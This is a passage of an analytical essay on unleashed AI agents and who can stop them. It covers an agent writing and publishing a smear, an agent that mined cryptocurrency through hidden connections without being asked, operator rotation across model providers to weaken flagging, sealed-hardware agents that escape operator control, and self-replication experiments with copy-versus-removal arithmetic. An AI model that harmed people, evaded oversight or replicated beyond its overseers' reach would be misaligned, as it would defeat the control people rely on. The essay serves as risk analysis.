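| Truth Terminal | Ayrey | Filtered its posts, but kept it running | Offensive content, later crypto promotion |
| ElizaOS | X | Suspended the accounts of the company and its founder | Unclear |
| AI Village | Sage | Told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email | Complaints from recipients |
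| Project Vend | The organisers | Took back control after the dispute over the CEO | An employee had misled the agent |
| Sami | Two writing platforms | Banned one account and suspended another | Unclear |
| OpenClaw on Claude subscriptions | Anthropic | Charged separately for use | Capacity |
| MJ Rathbun | The operator | Deleted the agent's machine | Reaction to the attack |

Operators made all the interventions that were clearly responses to an agent's conduct. The platforms may have had similar reasons, but outsiders can't tell. None of these cut-offs was a model company's response to what an agent had done. Such cases could easily exist without becoming public, because a company doesn't have to announce that it has closed an account, and a customer who was misusing the model is unlikely to complain.

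### The end of MJ Rathbun

The MJ Rathbun case is a good test of whether people who can stop an agent do so, because the harm was public, the victim complained loudly, and GitHub's records show when the agent was active.

| February 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 10th, evening | A 59-hour stretch of activity begins |
| Wednesday 11th | The agent publishes the attack, eight hours into the stretch |
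| Friday 13th, morning | The stretch ends |
| About the 17th | The operator comes forward |
| By Saturday 21st | The operator has deleted the agent's machine |

For its first eight hours the agent was apparently doing what many coding agents do, so no company would have had an obvious reason to cut it off. It then wrote and published the attack faster than a person could have, which left very little time to stop it. A model could have refused to write the post, or an approval step could have held it back. But someone has to know there is a problem before they can decide to revoke a key, and only the agent's operator was in a position to know in time.

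After publication, GitHub was better placed to act than any model company. Shambaugh wrote in the AI Incident Database that the agent used GitHub's command-line tool for its blog posts, comments and code proposals. GitHub could probably have stopped all three by suspending one account. A model company that revoked its key would have stopped the agent only briefly, because the agent could use other companies' models. The operator could have opened another GitHub account, but maintainers were by then looking out for this agent.

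Freezing the account would have stopped the code proposals that continued for days after the attack and left the old posts up as the public record Shambaugh wanted.

Members of the public tried to stop the agent. Commenters under the third of Shambaugh's posts listed in the AI Incident Database say that many people had left a string of text on the agent's GitHub pages that makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue. Others posted prompt injections. The agent carried on. An agent running on several companies' models could get past a string that affects only one company's. The string does seem to have affected chatbots it wasn't aimed at. When Shambaugh asked chatbots to research his case, they often stopped partway. He attributed this to safety filters, but the commenters thought the planted text was the more likely cause.

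According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, the operator finally shut the agent down by deleting its virtual machine and the rented server, and the agent's GitHub profile carried a notice that it would "cease all activity indefinitely". Shambaugh had asked for the shutdown, but the operator may already have decided on it by then.

The deletion ended the agent permanently. The operator said that it made the agent's "internal structure unrecoverable". It presumably also destroyed any transcripts on that machine and any earlier versions of SOUL.md, which could have shown whether the operator ordered the attack. A host or platform can suspend an account and keep a copy, but an operator with something to hide has a strong reason to delete the records. Here, the victim's request for a shutdown gave the operator a respectable reason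 to delete them.

An earlier shutdown would have prevented little further harm, though nobody could have known that on the first day. The agent attacked nobody else and mostly produced more unwanted code.

### Is provider control a safeguard?

The case for relying on model companies is that an agent on a closed model can't take its next step without an answer from the provider. The provider can therefore stop it without finding the operator, going to court or touching the operator's computer. The provider also reads the request before the agent acts, which a platform does not. And because there are few such companies, a handful of decisions could cover many agents. Anthropic's April change, for example, altered the terms for every OpenClaw user on a subscription on the same day.

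The April change also showed that Anthropic could tell OpenClaw's traffic from that of its own products, at least on subscriptions, which weakens the excuse that a provider can't be expected to notice anything. Anthropic had a strong incentive to do so because heavy use raises its costs, whereas an attack like Rathbun's harms a stranger who is not a customer and may not know which company's model wrote it. Recognising a framework is also much easier than recognising a smear, which looks like any other opinionated blog post until somebody checks the facts.

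An operator can also rotate between several model providers, as The Decoder reports that Rathbun's did, so each provider sees only part of the agent's activity. This may hide a single harmful act less than one would expect. The model that wrote the attack on Shambaugh probably received the character file, the rejection and the research on him in the same request, because it needed them to write the post. Rotation is better at hiding a pattern, such as a hundred emails that are each slightly suspicious but alarming together.

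It also makes the agent harder to stop once somebody has noticed. Suppose a harmful job takes 100 requests, and each company's software has a 2% chance of flagging any one of them. The chance of at least one flag in *n* requests is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| | All 100 requests to one company | 25 requests to each of four companies |
|---|---|---|
| At least one company flags something | 87% | 87% |
| Every company flags something | 87% | 2.5% |

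Somebody is as likely to notice as before, so the operator gains nothing in the first row. But a single company can now end only a quarter of the agent's requests, and each of the other three has about a 60% chance of having seen nothing wrong. The calculation assumes that the flags are independent and that the software judges each request separately. Software that looks for patterns over many requests would do worse against a rotating agent in both rows. The companies could make up much of the difference by warning one another about customers they had cut off, though it would be hard to match the accounts of an operator who signed up under four names.

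Timing is a more basic problem, since Rathbun's attack was public before anyone outside had reason to look for it. A cryptocurrency payment or an email to a stranger is equally hard to take back. Revocation can limit a long campaign, but only a refusal by the model or a limit on what the agent's tools can do will stop a single quick act in time. Allen and colleagues similarly argue that guardrails on a model's inputs and outputs will prove inadequate as agents gain access to infrastructure, and that the surrounding system needs its own defences. They work on some of the tools they recommend, but the thefts from agents with wallets support their argument, because a spending limit would have worked even if the model had been fooled.

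Providers' ability to cut off access therefore seems useful against careless operators, who mostly use one company and don't expect to need a second. It is much weaker against an operator who has prepared for losing an API key.

There is also a case against strengthening this power. Steinberger and Walters each accused a large company of using a cut-off against a competitor. Neither proved it, but Anthropic and X both sold products that competed with the people they restricted. A company that can stop a harmful agent within minutes can stop a rival's customers just as fast, and could give safety as the reason. Requiring the company to state a reason and hear an appeal would help, as long as the appeal comes after the cut-off. ElizaOS waited about six months to get its accounts back, a long time for a small company to be without its main channel, and the public still doesn't know which rule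 it allegedly broke.

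## Independence: agents designed to run without a provider

An operator who has prepared an agent to keep running after the loss of an API key can still stop it. Some developers have tried to give up that power by building agents whose accounts they could not log in to, but those agents still ran on machines that somebody could unplug. Researchers have since tested whether agents could get around this by copying themselves to new machines faster than people remove the copies.

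### Passwords that nobody knows

In October 2024 Nous Research, an AI research group, and Flashbots, which develops software for Ethereum, ran an agent on X with its account credentials inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor. Ayrey could log in to Truth Terminal's account at any time, so readers had to trust him about who wrote the posts. A sealed agent avoids this problem if its program sets a new password and never reveals it. The program must also control the account's email address, because anyone who can read that email can reset the password.

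Sealing the credentials makes it hard for a person to pose as the agent but does little to keep the agent running. Allen and colleagues list three properties a trusted computer can have: confidentiality, which means secrets stay hidden; integrity, which means outsiders can check which program ran; and availability, which means the computer keeps working even when somebody wants it to stop.

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
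|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | Yes | Yes | Only while the host keeps the machine on |
| Blockchain | Not by default | Yes | Yes, in principle |

The makers of the Nous and Flashbots agent had given up one of their own controls over it, but others could still have intervened. The host could have switched off the machine without knowing any password, and X could have suspended the account. If the model ran on another company's server, that company could have refused the agent's requests.

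In theory, running the whole agent on a blockchain would prevent any single host from shutting it down. But many computers on a blockchain repeat each calculation, which would make a large language model far too expensive to run. Developers could instead spread the agent over a network of sealed machines, called trusted execution environments. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS and Oasis, a blockchain network built from such machines, that lets developers run ElizaOS agents this way. If one machine goes offline, another could take over. The machines still share the network's software and use chips from a few makers, so a serious flaw in the software or chips could affect all of them at once.

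### Spore.fun

Spore.fun, which started in late 2024, ran agents on sealed hardware and planned for them to reproduce. Each agent was to issue a token and fund itself from the proceeds. An agent whose token did well could pay for a successor with an altered version of its character, while one whose token failed was supposed to shut down. The idea came from biological evolution, in which random variation and selection produce better-adapted organisms without a designer. Most earlier experiments in digital evolution ran in closed simulations, whereas Spore.fun's agents dealt with real buyers and real money.

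The project replaced the sponsor with a crowd of token buyers, which reduced the agents' dependence on one person. It did less to make them self-funding, since token sales bring in money only as long as there are new buyers. The selection method was also odd, because a token's price depends on attention. Agents would inherit whatever traits appealed to buyers at the time, which might not include any skill at surviving without them.

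Buyers could have stopped Spore.fun's agents by losing interest, the hosts of the sealed machines by turning them off, and the developers by no longer maintaining the software that created successors. Every agent used that software, so a fault in it would have prevented all further births. Having many agents doesn't make them much harder to stop if they all rely on the same service.

### When copies outrun removals

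Allen and colleagues use the phrase "unstoppable autonomous agents", which literally means agents that keep acting even when their operators and every company they deal with want them to stop. No known agent fits that description. Qu and colleagues offer a more precise test in the third level of their scheme, which an agent reaches if it copies itself faster than others can shut the copies down.

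Suppose 100 copies double in number every three days when nobody interferes, which is growth of about 26% a day. If people find and remove a fixed share of the copies each day, the number left after 30 days depends heavily on that share.

| Share removed each day | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|
| None | 102,400 |
| 15% | about 780 |
| 20.6% | 100 |
| 25% | about 18 |

The break-even share of copies removed each day is 1 − 2^(−1/*T*), where *T* is the doubling time in days. People would have to remove half of all copies every day to keep a replicator that doubled daily from growing. Removing a tenth each day would be enough to wipe out one that doubled weekly, so a slow replicator can survive only where few people are looking for it.

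The calculation assumes that both rates stay constant, but they would change. Copies would run out of easy machines to move to, and people would get better at finding the copies. On the other hand, a machine that has been cleaned but not secured can be infected again. The biggest omission is that the calculation treats each removal as separate. If all the copies send their requests to one model company, that company can disable them all by revoking a few API keys. The condition is a serious threat only for an agent whose copies carry their own model, with open or stolen weights.

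### Anthropic's experiments

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic on 12 October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman asked whether small open-weight models could spread across cheap household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. They concluded that small models "may be months away" from being able to do this. They also warned that people would struggle to stop the copies, since there would be no single machine whose loss disabled all the others.

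The conclusion is based on separate experiments that each tested a different part of the problem. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* names the models and gives most of the figures.

| Question | Model tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can a small model get an AI model running on unfamiliar hardware? | Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion weights | Yes, on eight of nine types |
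| Can cheap devices run a larger model together? | Gemma4-26B-A4B, with 26 billion weights | Yes, on 15 TV boxes, at 0.39 tokens a second |
| Can a model spread across a network without help? | GLM-5.2, with 744 billion weights | It reached all eight test devices in four of five trials and seven in the other |

The TV boxes cost about $55 each, or $825 for the set. At 0.39 tokens a second, they would need more than 21 minutes to write a 500-token reply, which would make them useless for a chatbot. They would be barely workable for an agent that didn't need to respond quickly. If it woke 48 times a day and wrote 500 tokens each time, it would spend about 17 hours a day writing, not counting the time it spent reading.

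The eight devices in the third experiment were software imitations of Android devices, running on cloud machines behind a firewall. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the researchers let anyone on the network access the devices without a login, and describe the result as an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for such a device, so it ran on a separate server and directed the copying. It installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device.

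The model being copied was therefore different from the one carrying out the copying. Switching off the separate server would have ended the process, so the experiment had a central point where it could be stopped, which the feared replicator would lack. No other open-weight model tested completed the sequence without direction from GLM-5.2.

Digital Trends describes a further test in which copies of the 9-billion-weight model read notes left by earlier copies. By the fifth generation, the success rate had risen from 45% to 84%. The weights presumably stayed the same, so the improvement came from the notes alone. This is a more practical version of Spore.fun's idea, because the copies inherited advice on how to do the job instead of a personality that had sold well. The improvement also means that tests of a single fresh copy could underestimate what its descendants might do.

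### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, with small replicators possible soon after. According to The Dispute Index, they call this a rough estimate. Some reports made a stronger claim. In *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, published in The Straits Times, Reuters reported that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year. Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would pass the same simplified test, in which access was left open.

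Even the weaker forecast looks fast. GLM-5.2 was available by June 2026, so a small model would have about half a year to catch up with a model nearly 30 times the size of the one on the TV boxes. As a rough comparison, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which runs on a home computer, was still slightly behind OpenAI's o3 ten months after o3's release. That is only one pair of models, and a small model could learn this particular job before it matched GLM-5.2 at everything. But it would not be surprising if this happened in 2027, and an error of a few months would hardly weaken the warning.

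The researchers also predicted "a future awash with agents running on all types of hardware", some of them outside human control, though they said this goes beyond their experiments. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes three forms this might take: a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a powerful hacking model that breaks into data centres quickly, and a model that tricks people into giving it computing credits. None of these agents would pay for their computing, so they would not need to break even, which agents that do pay have mostly failed to do.

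### What the critics dispute

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that the researchers had engineered the set-up to succeed. In a post that Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026) reproduces, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, called the work interesting engineering and wrote, "Evidence of AI worms spreading autonomously through the real world? Not yet." A worm is malware that copies itself between computers without human help. The Dispute Index lists The Register's Brandon Vigliarolo among those with similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

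Kurtzer and Shwartz-Ziv are right about what the experiments showed, and the study acknowledges most of their points. Their criticism of the forecast is less convincing, since the forecast is about models that don't exist yet. A test without security barriers can't show that a model could get past them, but it can show whether the model could do everything else, and until recently open-weight models apparently couldn't. Anthropic has a commercial reason to publicise the danger, since it sells access to closed models and the threat here comes from open ones, which is a good reason to want other groups to repeat the work.

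Some of the confusion came from reports that merged separate experiments. Formosa Deportiva's *What are self-replicating AI worms, and why is Anthropic worried about them?* says that a malicious program spread by itself through smart televisions. The televisions only ran a model, and the spreading happened on the imitation devices. Specialists, like journalists, also disagree about how serious such risks are. The same article quotes Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta and worries that his profession isn't taking them seriously enough.

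Other groups had already tested breaking in, which Anthropic left out. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes experiments from May 2026 by Palisade, an AI safety group in Berkeley. Models found a weakness in a web application, stole credentials, transferred a model's files and started a new server that could continue the attack. The researchers had told the models to replicate and pointed them at deliberately vulnerable systems. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected models to achieve far less on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

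A prototype worm from researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere goes further towards independence. Clark explains in *Import AI 467* that it uses open-weight models to take over computers, then runs those models on the victims' own graphics processors. Such a worm doesn't need a model company or a server that its maker pays for. It does need computers with powerful processors, and their owners are more likely than the owner of a TV box to notice that something is using them.

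Staying on a machine may prove harder than reaching it. In earlier tests by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, leading models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud company's website, but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access. Those results predate the models of 2026, but they concern removal, the half of the replication condition that the October experiments hardly tested, since nobody was trying to remove GLM-5.2's copies.

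### From past harm to future harm

These results bear on an argument about all the agents that people have released since 2023:

1. Some people will release harmful agents on purpose.
2. Such agents have done little harm so far because they were weak and depended on others.
3. Both limits are fading.
4. The small harm of the past is therefore a poor guide to the future.

Different people hold different parts of it, and the premises are not equally strong.

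#### People will release harmful agents

ChaosGPT is the usual evidence that people will deliberately unleash agents, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* took it as a sign that others would follow. Marino and Juels add crime as a more ordinary motive. They write that criminals can use "hench-agents" to carry out fraud and cyberattacks on a larger scale, and they cite research suggesting that even well-meaning people behave less ethically when an agent acts for them.

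The worst case, an agent that nobody can recall, would suit criminals poorly, though, because it might not obey orders or hand over the money. ChaosGPT's owner was probably joking. There may be very few people who both want a harmful agent beyond anyone's control and have the skill to build one.

A dangerous release doesn't require malice. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, which copied itself so quickly that many infected machines slowed to a stop. The makers of Spore.fun and of the sealed account on X gave up control of their agents with no apparent wish to hurt people. If an agent can copy itself faster than people can remove the copies, one reckless experiment is enough for it to persist. Agents also sometimes misbehave without a harmful instruction. Marino and Juels mention one under development at Alibaba that, without being asked, opened hidden network connections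 to mine cryptocurrency. The first premise is safe if it means that such releases will happen occasionally, but much less safe if it means that many capable people are waiting for the chance.

#### Weakness and dependence kept past harm small

There is a good case that these agents are weak. ChaosGPT could run code but could not devise a way to do damage with it, and the AI Village agents often could not determine whether they had finished a task.

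Dependence on model providers is a less convincing explanation for why harm stayed small. No provider is publicly known to have cut off an unleashed agent over its conduct, so actual cutoffs probably prevented little harm. Another possible explanation is that few operators wanted to hurt anyone. If that is the main reason, better models would change less than the argument implies.

Dependence on a provider may still have limited harm in less visible ways. Operators of closed models could not remove the models' safety training, and the customer records that each provider kept may have discouraged some of the most harmful uses. Most agents also stopped when someone stopped paying for them. Nobody knows how much each of these contributed, because there is no way to count the attacks that operators never attempted.

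In the premise, "small" describes only the harm that agents did through their own actions, such as unwanted emails, a smear and a few mistaken payments. Token buyers lost large sums, but the agents' skill had little to do with those losses.

#### Both limits are fading

Agents have become more capable. They also depend less on model companies, since good open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months and run on hardware operators can own. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, goes further and says that people are rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

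According to Tom's Hardware, the main obstacle to that last step is that models able to complete the copying reliably are too big for cheap devices. At 15 boxes for 26 billion weights, GLM-5.2 would need about 430 boxes for a single copy, and it would probably run even more slowly than the smaller model did. O'Reilly's point about monitoring also applies. Defenders can use better models too, so an agent that doesn't depend on a model company can still be easy to find and delete.

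Zhou and Freeman would answer that the gap is closing as small models improve and household devices get more memory. The Toronto prototype suggests that a replicator can also ignore cheap devices and look for computers that are already powerful enough. There is also no shortage of insecure devices. According to Cybernews, Kimwolf, a network of hijacked machines, included more than 1.8 million Android devices in 2025.

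The idea of an agent that runs without a provider conflates three kinds of independence, which are declining at different rates. Anyone with a suitable computer can now run an agent without relying on a model company. Sealed hardware can prevent an agent's own operator from controlling it, as long as the host cooperates. Agents have been independent of everybody only in experiments where nobody was trying to stop them.

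#### Past harm is a poor guide

If the premises hold, the absence of a disaster from 2023 to 2026 is weak evidence about agents with different abilities and weaknesses. ChaosGPT's failure does not rule out a disaster, but the argument gives no reason to expect one.

In the Engadget feature *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) judges the threat less novel than it seems. If that is right, ordinary worms may be a better guide to it than the record of AI agents. WannaCry and NotPetya caused tens of billions of dollars in damage without any AI, often by exploiting flaws that already had a fix. A self-copying agent could therefore do a great deal of harm even if it were no more sophisticated than ordinary malware. The history of worms is also mildly encouraging, because ordinary malware can have simple weaknesses. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins halted WannaCry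 within hours, mainly by registering a web address that the worm checked before spreading.

Zhou and Freeman expect an AI worm to be more adaptable than an ordinary one, because it could figure out unfamiliar devices by itself. An ordinary worm can use only the methods its author gave it, but a worm that carries a capable model could look for new ones. Its speed would depend on its hardware. On 15 TV boxes it would generate about 34,000 tokens a day, so people would have some time to respond. If it ran on a hijacked server with good graphics processors, they might have very little time, although servers are also the most likely to be monitored.
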